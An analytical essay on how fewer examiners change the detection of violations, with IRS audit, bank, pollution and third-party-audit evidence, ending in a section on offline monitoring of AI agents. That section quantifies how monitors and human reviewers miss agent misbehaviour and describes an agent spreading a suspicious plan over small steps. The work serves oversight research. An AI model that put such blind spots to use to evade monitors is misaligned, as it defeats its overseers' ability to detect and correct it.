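| Savings institutions, 1983 | Two field supervisors left, 28% fewer examinations | Risky assets up 3 to 5 points on average, over 7 by the end of 1985 | Within a year | Risk stopped rising, but failures followed |
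| Small banks, 2004–2011 | Nearest regulatory office closed | Lending up 6% to 10%, more risk | After the closure | Not studied |
| Coal plants, 2018–19 | Most EPA staff away for 30 days | Haze up 15% to 20%, no detectable change in monitored gases | Within 30 days | No difference over the next 57 days |
| Individual taxpayers, from 2008 | Audit rate halved | More misreporting of income that is hard to check | Two or three tax years | Not tested separately |
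| Companies, 2011–2021 | Lower forecast IRS budgets | More aggressive tax positions | Possibly before the cut | Not tested separately |

Not all the responses in the table involved breaking rules. Most of the extra lending was legal, and a company can openly take an aggressive tax position and defend it successfully. These cases show that firms take more risk when overseers withdraw, which is related to rule-breaking but distinct from it.

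How easily behaviour recovers seems to depend on what people did while oversight was withdrawn. A power station can turn its filters back up in a day, but a bank cannot quickly take back a ten-year property loan. The plants also could not take back the particles they had already released.

In most of these cases, several parts of oversight weakened together. Dallas lost examinations, experience and the people who acted on what examiners found, so the extra risk could reflect a lower chance of detection or a lower chance of action after detection. An agency choosing between keeping examiners and keeping enforcement staff therefore learns little from the total effect. Kandrac and Schlusche also note that an earlier study of bank regulators found no link between the number of examiners and how lenient a regulator was.

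Overseers also help people comply, and staff cuts reduce that help. A bank may take a bad risk because no supervisor warned it, and a taxpayer may make an honest mistake because nobody answered the phone. The paper on tax filings is the only one of these studies that gives separate estimates for enforcement and assistance, and it measures only whether people filed.

Finally, each study reports an average response. A 5-point rise in the share of risky assets could mean that every firm took slightly more risk, or that one in ten raised its share by 50 points while the rest did nothing. Under the threshold model, if only a few firms have responded so far, many others may be close to their thresholds and could respond to the next cut.

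## What a fall in detected violations shows

When an agency finds fewer violations than it did the year before, people may be committing fewer violations, the agency may be detecting a smaller share of them, or both. The agency knows only the number found, which is the number committed multiplied by the detection probability, and many combinations of the two give the same result. Economists call this an identification problem, and collecting more of the same data does not solve it.

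The additional tax that IRS examiners proposed fell by 16% between fiscal 2023 and 2025, while the tax people paid rose by 13.2%, according to figures in the Journal of Accountancy. Taxpayers may have become more honest, but the same changes could occur if incomes rose and the IRS lost experienced examiners, leaving a staff that found less to correct.

The table gives four explanations for the same fall at the 20-examiner agency, which receives 10,000 reports a year and examines some of them at random.

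| What happened | False reports | Examinations | Sensitivity d | False reports found | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 500 | 0.6 | 30 | 6% |
| People became more honest | 700 | 500 | 0.6 | 21 | 4.2% |
| Examiners rushed | 1,000 | 500 | 0.42 | 21 | 4.2% |
| Examiners left | 1,000 | 350 | 0.6 | 21 | 6% |
| Examiners left, the rest rushed and people became less honest | 1,200 | 350 | 0.5 | 21 | 6% |

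The agency can rule out some of these explanations because it knows how many examinations it carried out. If it still did 500, for example, fewer examinations can't explain the fall. But it can't tell whether people became more honest or examiners rushed, because in both cases it finds 21 false reports in 500 examinations. When an agency selects reports at random, the hit rate is the share of reports that are false multiplied by d, so a change in either can change the hit rate.

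### Why the hit rate does not settle it

Most agencies don't select reports at random, which makes the hit rate even harder to interpret. Suppose that half of the 10,000 reports come from a risky industry, where 15% are false, and half from a safer one, where 5% are false. The agency examines 250 reports from each and finds 30 false ones, a hit rate of 6%. After losing 30% of its examiners, it uses all 350 remaining examinations on the risky industry. It now finds about 32 false reports, and its hit rate rises to 9%.

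Both figures have improved, although nobody's behaviour has changed and the agency is examining fewer reports. If false reports in the safer industry then doubled from 250 to 500, neither figure would change, because the agency no longer examines that industry.

The IRS's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, told lawmakers in 2026 that the agency is using technology to target audits more efficiently, according to NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026). If the technology works, the agency's hit rate should rise even if taxpayers' honesty does not change. Staff cuts may lower it. Kiplinger's *Fewer Agents, Fewer Audits* reports that the cuts appear to be increasing the number of audits that end with no change to the return. An agency that gets better at choosing cases but worse at examining them could report a steady hit rate even if compliance changed a great deal.

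Comparing hit rates within one industry from year to year removes the effect of moving examiners between industries, but the rates can still change because examiners choose better cases within the industry or examine them less thoroughly.

### Random examinations

Random selection removes the effect of targeting and also makes it harder for people to avoid examination. The IRS audits a random sample of individual returns through its National Research Program. It samples high earners at a higher rate so that it has enough of them to study, then gives each of their returns less weight in the totals.

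*Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) covers 105,167 sampled returns for tax years 2006 to 2013, including 12,003 from the top 1% by reported income. Examiners found that people had failed to report 4.0% of their true income. The official estimate for the period is about 11%, because the IRS adds an allowance for what examiners missed. Nearly two-thirds of the estimated misreporting is therefore income that examiners did not find.

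The official estimate of the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time, includes the same kind of allowance. The IRS's *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016* (2022) estimates underreported individual income tax at $278 billion a year, or 17% of the tax people should have reported on returns filed on time.

Random audits are better at measuring changes in unreported income than its total. If equally skilled examiners use the same methods and find 4% of income unreported one year and 5% a few years later, compliance has probably worsened, even if they missed a lot both times. After a staff cut, the examiners may be less skilled or have less time, so a lower figure could mean they are missing more.

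Measuring change also takes a large sample. Suppose the share of false reports at the 20-examiner agency rises from 10% to 12%. If d is 0.6, the hit rate in a random sample rises from 6% to 7.2%. The agency would need about 6,700 random examinations before the rise and another 6,700 after it to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the rise from sampling noise. After the staff cut, it can do only 350 examinations of any kind.

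### Comparing examiners

The IRS uses a method called detection-controlled estimation to estimate what examiners missed. Jonathan Feinstein developed the method, which uses differences between examiners, in papers from 1989 onwards. If two examiners receive similar returns and one finds twice as much misreporting, the other is probably missing something.

Feinstein's 1991 study, which produced the estimate that examiners find about half of unreported income, has one equation for evasion and one for detection. For taxpayer i and examiner j, they are, in simplified notation:

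evasion: E = a + b × (taxpayer's characteristics) + chance, or zero if this is negative

detection: S = m + n × (features of the return) + (skill of examiner j) + chance, kept between 0 and 1.

E is the income the taxpayer failed to report, and S is the share of it that the examiner finds. The taxpayer's characteristics include income and whether they run a business or farm. The IRS records only the amount found, which is E × S. When it records nothing, either the taxpayer was honest or the examiner missed everything, so

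P(nothing found) = P(no evasion) + P(evasion) × P(examiner misses all of it).

The method finds the values that make the actual audit results most likely. Feinstein estimated a separate skill level for each examiner who had audited at least 15 returns in the sample. There were 43 such examiners in each of the two years he studied. His earlier models assumed that an examiner found either all of the evasion on a return or none of it, but the 1991 model also allowed examiners to find part of it.

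If an agency assigns returns at random to two examiners, the true violation rate should be about the same in both sets. If one examiner then finds violations in 30% of her returns and the other in 15% of his, she is about twice as likely as he is to detect a violation.

Suppose one examiner finds violations in 30% of cases and another finds them in 15% of similar cases. If the first examiner misses nothing, the true rate is 30% and the second catches half of all violations. If the first catches only 80%, the true rate is 30/0.8 = 37.5% and the second catches 40%. The results would even fit a true rate of 100%, with the first catching 30% and the second 15%. The comparison shows only the examiners' relative skill, so the analyst has to assume something about the better examiner to estimate the true rate. The IRS's method assumes that the best examiners find everything.

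The comparison fails if the agency gives suspicious returns to its better examiners. If 40% of her returns and 20% of his contained violations, she would report violations in 30% of returns and he in 15%, even if each caught 75% of them. It also fails if examiners report violations that aren't there. If the true rate were 20% and she found every violation but also wrongly accused one honest taxpayer in eight, she would again report violations in 30% of returns. Feinstein's model rules out false accusations, which he says fits IRS "folklore".

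Having both examiners check the same returns would provide some of the missing information. Suppose that in 1,000 returns she finds 300 violations and he finds 150, and that 120 of his are also on her list. She has caught 80% of the violations he found. If she caught the same share of all violations, the total would be 300/0.8 = 375. If all 150 of his were on her list, the estimate would be 300. These estimates are probably too low, because both examiners tend to catch the obvious violations, which makes her look more thorough than she is. The check also doubles the staff time, and it can't account for violations too well hidden for either examiner to find.

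### A sudden increase in scrutiny

An outside event that suddenly improves detection can reveal earlier violations. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after the fraud at its client Enron, and its other clients had to find new auditors. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales used the collapse to estimate how much corporate fraud normally goes undetected. Andersen's former clients came under extra scrutiny, so frauds they had begun before the collapse were more likely to be detected than similar frauds at other companies.

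Suppose the same share F of companies in both groups had committed fraud, and investigators detect a fraud with probability d₁ at Andersen's former clients and d₀ at other companies. They then find fraud at a share F × d₁ of the former clients and F × d₀ of the others. Dividing the second share by the first cancels the unknown F and leaves d₀/d₁. Since d₁ is at most 1, d₀ is at most d₀/d₁. If investigators found fraud at 6% of Andersen's former clients and 2% of other companies, d₀, the normal chance of detection, would be at most one in three.

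Dyck, Morse and Zingales concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. They estimated that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. They treat their estimate of the hidden share as a minimum, because the period of extra scrutiny they used for comparison may have missed some frauds too.

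The main assumption is that Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies, and Enron's fraud is a reason to doubt it. If they had committed fraud 1.5 times as often, a threefold difference in detected fraud would mean that scrutiny had only doubled the chance of detection. The normal chance of detection could then be as high as one in two. The new auditors might also have been stricter about what counted as fraud, to avoid blame for Andersen's mistakes.

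Extra scrutiny can make behaviour look worse just as it starts to improve. Enforcement actions in the Dallas savings district rose in 1986 because visiting supervisors were finding problems from earlier years, when there was little oversight.

### Evasion that random audits miss

In the random audits of 2006 to 2013, examiners found that people across most of the income distribution had failed to report 4% to 5% of their income, but the top 0.01% had failed to report only 0.6%. Guyton and colleagues found strong evidence that examiners missed a lot of what the richest Americans hid, so the low figure may not mean that the very rich are unusually honest.

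Ordinary IRS audits covered about 17% of the top 0.01% each year and proposed $967 million a year in additional tax. Even if everyone else in the group had paid in full, the group would have evaded at least 1.2% of the tax it owed. Random audits put evasion below 0.05%. The random sample includes few people at the very top, and the researchers acknowledge that the difference may not be statistically significant. But they argue that the random-audit estimate would be too low under any plausible assumption about the people the IRS did not audit.

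Offshore accounts are part of the explanation. After the US government began a crackdown in 2008, tens of thousands of people disclosed accounts they had probably been hiding. Of the people who first reported a tax-haven account between 2009 and 2011, 187 had already been randomly audited, and examiners had noticed the missing account reports in fewer than five cases. Examiners did not specifically check for these reports before tax year 2009, but they also missed nearly all of them in the 41 audits where they did check. These samples are small and exclude anyone whom an earlier audit had already brought into compliance.

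Private businesses account for even more. Partnerships and S corporations, whose profits are taxed as their owners' income, provide up to 45% of the income of the highest earners. In a random audit of an owner, the examiner rarely checks the business's books. The audits of individuals found about 5% of income from partnerships and S corporations unreported, but when the IRS randomly audited 4,515 S corporations for tax years 2003 and 2004, it found about 20% of their net income unreported.

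Detection-controlled estimation can't fully correct for undetected violations, because it estimates only what the best examiners would have found. If none of them has access to foreign bank records, even the most skilled will miss accounts hidden abroad, and the estimate will leave those accounts out.

Guyton and colleagues explain why such evasion is concentrated among the rich by adding a fixed cost of concealment to Allingham and Sandmo's model. A shell company that costs $50,000 to set up makes no sense for someone hiding $10,000 of tax, but may be worth it for someone hiding $5 million. Rich people also face more audits, which gives them more reason to pay for concealment.

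### How much is hidden at the top?

The original 2021 version of *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, by Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, estimated that unreported income rises from about 7% of true income in the bottom half of the distribution to 21% in the top 1%. Of that 21%, 6 percentage points were sophisticated evasion that random audits had missed. The figures include honest mistakes as well as deliberate evasion.

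The 2025 revision emphasizes the uncertainty more and gives low, central and high estimates. The central estimate assumes that Americans held $1,058 billion in tax havens in 2007, hid 95% of it and earned a taxable return of 6%, which gives about $60 billion a year in hidden income. It also assumes that partnerships and S corporations failed to report 20% of their business income. The last column below adds the IRS's allowance for what ordinary examiners missed, using the researchers' central assumption about who earned that income.

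| Sophisticated evasion included | Top 1%'s share of all unreported income | Share of top 1%'s income unreported | With the allowance for missed income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 2.3% | 12.4% |
| Low estimate | 20.7% | 5.6% | 14.1% |
| Central estimate | 33.0% | 9.2% | 17.1% |
| High estimate | 44.2% | 14.9% | 21.8% |

The original estimate of 21% for the top 1% is now close to the high end of this range. The evidence that random audits miss evasion at the top is much stronger than the evidence for any one figure. Later data support some of the offshore assumptions. Banks' reports for 2015 to 2018 showed about $2 trillion of American wealth in tax havens, which is roughly what the central estimate would imply after ordinary growth.

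The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter reach a lower figure for the top 1%. According to Guyton and colleagues, Auten and Splinter assume that this group earns a constant share of all unreported income, about 18%, and defend the assumption by saying that they fitted their model to audit data. Guyton and colleagues reply that those data leave out most offshore and business evasion. Their own range for the share, with the allowance for missed income, is 21.9% to 39.4%. They add that their central estimate broadly agrees with Auten and Splinter's discussion of offshore evasion.

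Much of the remaining uncertainty is about who earned the income in the IRS's allowance for what examiners missed. If this income is distributed like the misreporting examiners found, much of it belongs to ordinary self-employed people. If each type of missed income is instead distributed like that type of income overall, far more belongs to the top 1%, who in 2012 received 83% of capital gains and 78% of business income from partnerships and S corporations. The choice between these assumptions changes the estimated share of income that the top 0.1% fails to report by about 10 percentage points. The audits can't show which assumption is right, because examiners did not find the missed income.

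Public debate tends to use a single number. Natasha Sarin, an economist and law professor, told NPR that roughly the top 1% of earners are responsible for about a third of the tax gap. That is close to their 36% share of unpaid federal income tax in the 2021 version of the study.

### Measuring compliance with fewer examiners

When an agency loses examiners, its managers have a reason to cut random examinations first, because targeted ones usually find more violations. With fewer random examinations, the agency is less able to tell whether the staff cut has made people less honest.

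Losing skilled examiners can also make compliance look better. In the example with two examiners, suppose the one who finds violations in 30% of returns retires. An analyst who assumes that the best remaining examiner misses nothing will then estimate the true violation rate at 15%, half the earlier estimate, even though taxpayers' behaviour hasn't changed.

The IRS's random audits had gaps long before 2025. The agency last ran a random audit programme for partnerships in 1982, and its only recent one for S corporations covered 2003 and 2004. For tax year 2016, the programme for individuals covered only certain kinds of return, such as those claiming the child tax credit, according to the IRS. Fewer than 0.1% of large partnerships now face any audit, so the agency has little current evidence about how honestly they report.

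The IRS does not appear to have announced whether its random audits have continued at full size since the 2025 cuts. These audits follow the procedures of the division for small businesses and self-employed people, which put a hold on new examinations in 2025. If the hold included random audits, it may have left a gap in the data just as many revenue agents were leaving. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald reports that Bisignano told senators in April 2026 that the IRS was reviewing the tax gap. To measure how the cuts affected compliance, the review would need random audits of returns filed after the cuts began.

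Even with those audits, an answer would take years. The IRS published its estimates for tax years 2014 to 2016 in October 2022. At that pace, an estimate that included 2025 returns would appear in about 2031.

*The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026* (Holtzblatt, 2026) gives an example of how this delay affects Congress. By mid-April 2026, a new deduction for overtime pay had 25 million claims. The Tax Policy Center, where Holtzblatt works, had estimated that it would benefit 9% of tax units (people or couples who would file together), and she doubts that differing definitions fully explain the mismatch. Employers did not have to report overtime separately for 2025, so taxpayers worked out the amount themselves. Tax gap studies take so long that the deduction will expire, at the end of 2028, before Congress has reliable data on how many claims were wrong.

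The IRS has also changed other measures during the cuts. In 2026 it replaced its long-standing measure of telephone service with two new ones, but Holtzblatt notes that it has not released past figures for them, so nobody can tell whether service has improved or worsened. It also stopped reporting a measure of taxpayer satisfaction, explaining only that an agreement between agencies had ended in 2025.

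## Automated checks and outside reports in place of examiners

Treasury leaders expect AI to help offset the IRS's staff losses and increase tax collection, according to *Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Internal Revenue Service* (Hill, 2025), a memo from TIGTA's acting head to the Treasury secretary. Whether technology can do this depends on what replaces the examiners. Employers and banks can send the agency their own reports, which software compares with the taxpayer's. Sensors or software can check every site or return. Private auditors can also do the examinations. Each substitute raises the detection probability, p, for some violations and leaves it unchanged for others.

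### Matching one report against another

When an employer tells the tax authority what it paid each worker, the authority has a second account of the same income. Software can compare the two accounts for every worker, so someone who leaves out wages is likely to be caught even if no examiner ever opens the return. If matching reveals a violation with probability m, and examiners choose reports at random, then

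p = m + (1 − m) × c × d.

At the 20-examiner agency, the staff cut lowers c × d from 3% to 2.1%. If matching reveals a type of violation 95% of the time, p falls only from 95.2% to 95.1%. But m is zero for a violation that contradicts no outside record, so p falls by 30%, from 3% to 2.1%.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Both the audits and the letters led people to declare more of the income that only they report.

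The 2010 draft of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* gives an evasion rate of 0.3% for income that third parties also report and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reports. Third parties report 95% of all income, so the overall rate is about 2% (0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 37%).

This largely explains why most people pay their taxes although audits are rare. The audit rate is a poor measure of p for someone whose whole income comes from wages, because matching puts p close to 1. Honesty is then the better choice even for someone with no conscience.

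Danes declared about 63% of the income that nobody else reported, although the threshold rule predicts that they would declare almost none. Conscience and an exaggerated fear of audits may explain some of this. Some of the income may also leave traces, for example when a business customer deducts the payment. The true evasion rate could be higher than 37%, because auditors miss some hidden income.

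The experiment assigned audits at random, but not third-party reporting. People who choose self-employment may be more willing to cheat than people who choose a salaried job, which would exaggerate the effect of the reporting. Such a difference is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 0.3% to 37%.

Matching also requires a third party with no reason to help misreport income. A large employer gains little by understating one clerk's wages, and its own accounts would have to agree with the false figure. A builder who pays a labourer in cash may be as keen as the labourer to keep the payment off the books. The owner of a private partnership is even better placed to misreport, because the owner may control the business that reports the income. Matching can show that the owner copied the partnership's figure correctly, but not that the figure was right.

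### Software that checks everything

Software and sensors can bring coverage, c, close to 100%. Detection then depends almost entirely on sensitivity, d, which can vary widely between kinds of violation. For example, the instruments in American coal plants' chimneys measured gases but not soot.

Suppose that of the 1,000 false reports the 20-examiner agency receives, 600 contradict a record the agency holds and 400 claim invented cash expenses. New software reads all 10,000 reports. It catches 90% of the first kind and none of the second. In the last row of the table, the 14 examiners left after the staff cut choose at random among the reports the software did not flag.

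| Who checks | Found: contradicts a record (of 600) | Found: invented expenses (of 400) | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 examiners | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Software alone | 540 | 0 | 540 |
| Software and 14 examiners | 541 | 9 | 550 |

The software finds 18 times as many violations as the examiners did, but if it replaces them, people who invent expenses will have no chance of being caught, so no penalty will deter them. If half of the people whose reports contradict a record learned this and began inventing expenses instead, the software would find 270 false reports out of 1,000, half as many as before, even though nobody had become more honest.

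The IRS keeps its selection criteria secret so that evaders can't work around them, as PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* (2026) explains. Secrecy slows such workarounds, but it is less effective against tax advisers with many clients, who can compare which returns drew a letter.

### Why a second check may add nothing

An agency might try to raise low sensitivity by adding a second check. If two checks each catch 80% of violations and their misses are independent, a violation escapes both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so together they catch 96%. If the second check is a copy of the first, it misses the same violations, and the pair still catches 80%.

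Most pairs of checks fall somewhere between. If each misses a share q of violations and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that escapes both is

q² + ρq(1 − q).

If two checks each miss 20% of cases (q = 0.2) and the correlation between their misses is 0.5 (ρ = 0.5), 12% of cases escape both checks and the pair catches 88%. Adding the second check raises detection by 8 percentage points, half the 16-point gain from an independent check.

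Adding more automated checks of the same type doesn't help catch violations that none of them can detect. Suppose 15% of violations leave no trace in the data that the software reads, and each program catches 94% of the rest, or about 80% of the total. Two programs that err independently on the violations that do leave a trace catch 84.7% of the total, and adding more programs can't raise the rate above 85%.

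A weaker check can add more than a stronger one if it works differently from the checks already in place. If software catches 80% of violations, adding an examiner who independently catches only half would raise detection to 90%. Independence is hard to achieve, however, because examiners often rely on the same records as the software. If neither has foreign bank records, for example, both will miss an offshore account.

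An agency can test whether two checks share a blind spot by planting false reports among the real ones and counting how many of the first check's misses the second catches. When two independent checks each catch 80% of false reports, the second should catch about 80% of the first's misses, whereas an identical check catches none of them. The test covers only the kinds of violation the agency thought to plant.

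### The IRS's plans for AI

In May 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that an "AI boom" would help make up for the IRS's staff cuts. The IRS had 126 active uses of AI that June, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. PYMNTS puts the number in August 2022 at 10. But *GAO Report Reveals Gaps in IRS AI Workforce Planning, Inventory Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that 61% of the 126 were still in development and that more than a quarter of the entries did not state the expected benefit.

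Few of the IRS's publicly listed AI tools are designed to find violations. The Treasury's public inventory included 61 IRS uses of AI in January 2026, and only two of those in operation involved fraud, according to FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*. One creates artificial data to test the agency's systems and simulate fraud. The other combines the results of several machine-learning models to flag possible fraud for a person to review. Combining models helps only to the extent that they miss different cases. The public list probably understates the agency's detection work, because the IRS withholds 65 of its 126 uses as sensitive or as research.

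The IRS has meanwhile lost many of the people who would build and maintain such tools. Its technology department shrank by 42% between January 2025 and January 2026, TIGTA reports. Of its staff, 2,497 people (29%) resigned or otherwise left, and the IRS reassigned another 1,143 (13%) to the chief operating officer's staff. The reassigned employees still work for the IRS, so the 42% figure overstates the agency's loss of technical skill. TIGTA also counted staff by job classification instead of department and found a fall of 16%, according to FedScoop's January article.

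Staff losses had already stopped some of the IRS's AI work. The chief technology officer's AI team had lost half its staff by May 2025 and suspended or paused support for 10 of its 11 projects, according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency's 'AI efforts will not succeed,' GAO says*. The research division lost 63 people who had worked on AI at least part of the time. The IRS later rehired some of them but moved many of those it rehired to other work.

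One official in that division told GAO that the IRS might shelve a model trained to flag returns for audit, because the agency might have nobody left to do the audits. Others pointed out that fewer audits produce less data for training future models. Software that selects cases depends on examiners to supply the examples it learns from and to act on what it flags.

Bisignano, the IRS's chief executive, told senators in April 2026 that the staff cuts had done no harm and credited technology for the most successful filing season in history, according to FedScoop's *IRS IT department has shrunk 42% under Trump*. A good filing season means that the IRS processed returns and paid refunds smoothly, which it could do without noticing that more of the returns were false. Hill's memo reports that the IRS stopped refunds on 99% of the fraudulent returns it identified, which likewise leaves out the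 fraud it missed. The unit that catches fraudulent refunds had lost 18% of its staff by May 2025, and TIGTA estimated that this could let nearly $360 million in such refunds through in the next filing season.

The IRS is still relying on technology. It had hired more than 4,000 people in 2026 by October, but its headcount had barely changed, according to Heckman (2026), *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*.

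### How much would AI have to improve?

The IRS may need only a modest improvement from AI. The 20-examiner agency could lose 30% of its examiners and still find 30 false reports a year if software raised the share of false reports among those it examines from 10% to 14.3%. If the remaining examiners also rushed, the share would have to reach 17.1%. An agency that already chooses well which reports to examine has less room for such a gain, and people whose false reports look clean would be less likely to be caught than before.

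AI could also save examiners' time. PYMNTS reports that IRS revenue agents can use it to draft audit reports and document requests. If it cut each examination from 40 hours to 28 without lowering sensitivity, the 14 remaining examiners could do the original 500 examinations a year.

No result published so far in 2026 appears to show whether AI has achieved either of these at the IRS. Hill writes only that machine learning "may" reduce the share of audits that end with no change. The simulated gains from better targeting of workplace inspections are encouraging, but they come from a different agency and from models that were never used to choose real inspections.

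The IRS could settle the question with an experiment. It would select some returns with AI and others with its older method, mix them and give them to examiners who don't know which is which. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of no-change audits from 40% to 35%, it would need about 1,470 audits in each group. That is feasible for an agency that closes almost 500,000 audits a year. The IRS should also track the additional tax found, because a model can reduce no-change audits by choosing returns with small, obvious errors.

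### Private auditors in Gujarat

An agency short of examiners can require firms to hire private ones. Gujarat has done this since 1996 for plants that could pollute heavily. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. An auditor who reports too many violations may lose the client.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement with 473 plants over two years. About half kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, while other plants paid about 24,000. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose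 readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the existing system, auditors reported 73% of their readings for particulates (soot and dust) as between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. When engineers measured the same plants, only 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were over the limit, compared with 7% in the auditors' reports. Many auditors had probably not measured anything, because the usual fee was too low to cover the cost of taking samples.

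Across all pollutants, engineers found about 44% of readings over the limit and auditors reported about 16%, so the auditors disclosed at most 35% of the violations. Under the new arrangement, the figures were about 38% and 33%, which raises that maximum to 86%. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more violations where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the new system did not simply attract more honest people.

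About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Many of these plants stayed above the limit, so the share of readings within it hardly rose.

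The average depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations but remained statistically significant at the 5% level. They consider the extreme readings genuine because the same plants had records of violations and high readings for other pollutants.

The experiment tested its changes as a package, so it can't show which one made auditors honest. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. An auditor on a fixed fee could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and repeating them would do little to deter an auditor who depended on the plant for next year's work.

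Repeating a fifth of the readings still takes skilled people, but it lets the same number of them oversee more readings. If the 20-examiner agency used all 350 of its remaining examinations to recheck outside audits, it could recheck a fifth of 1,750 audits. If the rechecks kept the auditors as accurate as the agency's own examiners, p would be 17.5% × 0.6 = 10.5%, five times the 2.1% the agency achieves alone. Somebody would have to pay for the 1,750 audits, and the agency would have no examiners left for other work.

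### Violations that still need an examiner

Matching works well in place of examiners where an independent party already reports the same fact, as employers do for wages. It does little for cash businesses, invented expenses and income that passes through companies the taxpayer controls. Legislatures can extend matching by requiring more reports, but they also create gaps, as when the United States allowed a deduction for overtime pay that employers did not have to report separately in 2025.

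Some violations are hard to detect even with complete records, because identifying them requires judgement. Whether a bank has overvalued a loan, or a company has a business reason for a transaction beyond saving tax, depends on facts that may not be in any database. An examiner can question the people involved, notice that an answer makes no sense and ask for a document that nobody had thought to collect. Software may help prepare the questions, but someone with the authority to demand answers has to ask them and follow up.

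Detecting new methods of cheating also requires examiners, at least at first. An agency can use random examinations to discover new schemes and update its models, but only if its examiners are skilled enough to recognise something unfamiliar.

Examiners left with these cases will look less productive. In the example with invented expenses, the software removes 540 false reports before the examiners start, which lowers the share of false reports from 10% to 4.9%. The examiners are as skilled as before, but their hit rate drops from 6% to 2.9%. A manager who judged them by hit rate might dismiss them, although nobody else at the agency could find an invented expense.

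## How much of AI agents' work can be reviewed

Companies that run AI agents already use an automated monitor, usually another AI model, to read what the agents did and flag anything suspicious. People then look at some of the flags. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes this arrangement at AI developers, which use their own agents for work such as safety research and training new models. Offline monitoring happens after the agent has acted, so it can reveal misbehaviour but can't stop the first instance.

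### Actions, sessions and code changes

A reviewer can check a single action by an agent, such as running a command or opening a file, or a whole session, meaning everything the agent did on one task. A reviewer can also check only the result, which for a programming agent is usually a pull request (a code change that someone has to approve).

An agent's results take the least time to review, but an agent can submit a flawless code change after reading passwords it had no permission to use. Reviewing actions one at a time misses plans spread over many steps. IT Brief Australia describes an OpenAI agent that assembled suspicious material in small pieces, so that no single step looked obviously wrong. The record of a whole session shows such a plan, but it may be too long for a person to read closely. A company that reviews 90% of its agents' code changes may therefore have seen very little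 of what those agents did.

### From a session to a finding

For misbehaviour to come to light, the monitor has to read the session and flag it, and then a person has to open the flag and recognise the problem. If reviewers choose flags at random, the detection probability is

p = share monitored × monitor sensitivity × share of flags reviewed × reviewer accuracy.

This calculation multiplies coverage by sensitivity, once for the monitor and once for the reviewers. Reviewer accuracy is the probability that a reviewer recognises misbehaviour in a flagged session that contains it.

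Suppose that a company's agents complete a million sessions a day and misbehave in 10 of them. The monitor reads every session, flags 90% of the misbehaviour and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions. That produces 9 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. Reviewers have time for 2,000, or about 20%, and recognise misbehaviour 80% of the time. So

p = 1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 14.4%.

On an average day the company finds 1.4 of the 10 cases. The monitor misses 1 and the reviewers misjudge 0.4. The monitor flags the other 7.2, but nobody opens those flags.

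When nearly all flags are false alarms and reviewers can't keep up, the share they review is roughly K/(fN), where K is the number of flags they can handle, f is the false alarm rate and N is the number of sessions. With s for the monitor's sensitivity and a for the reviewers' accuracy, and every session monitored,

p ≈ s × a × K/(fN).

Staffing and workload affect p only through the ratio K/N, so doubling the number of agents has the same effect as dismissing half the reviewers.

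| Change from the example | Flags a day | Share reviewed | p | Found a day | Missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,009 | 20% | 14.4% | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Half the reviewers | 10,009 | 10% | 7.2% | 0.7 | 9.3 |
| Twice the sessions | 20,018 | 10% | 7.2% | 1.4 | 18.6 |
| Monitor flags all misbehaviour | 10,010 | 20% | 16.0% | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| False alarms fall to 0.2% | 2,009 | almost 100% | 71.7% | 7.2 | 2.8 |
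| False alarms fall to 0.2%, sensitivity to 60% | 2,006 | almost 100% | 47.9% | 4.8 | 5.2 |

Like the tax agency, the company finds as many cases after its workload doubles as before, so it gets no warning from its incident count.

The bottom rows show that when a company's reviewers are already overwhelmed, a more sensitive monitor barely helps, but one that raises fewer false alarms helps a great deal, even if it misses four times as much misbehaviour. Harmless sessions fill the queue here, so this congestion differs from the kind in which violators protect one another. If 20 sessions contained misbehaviour instead of 10, p would hardly change.

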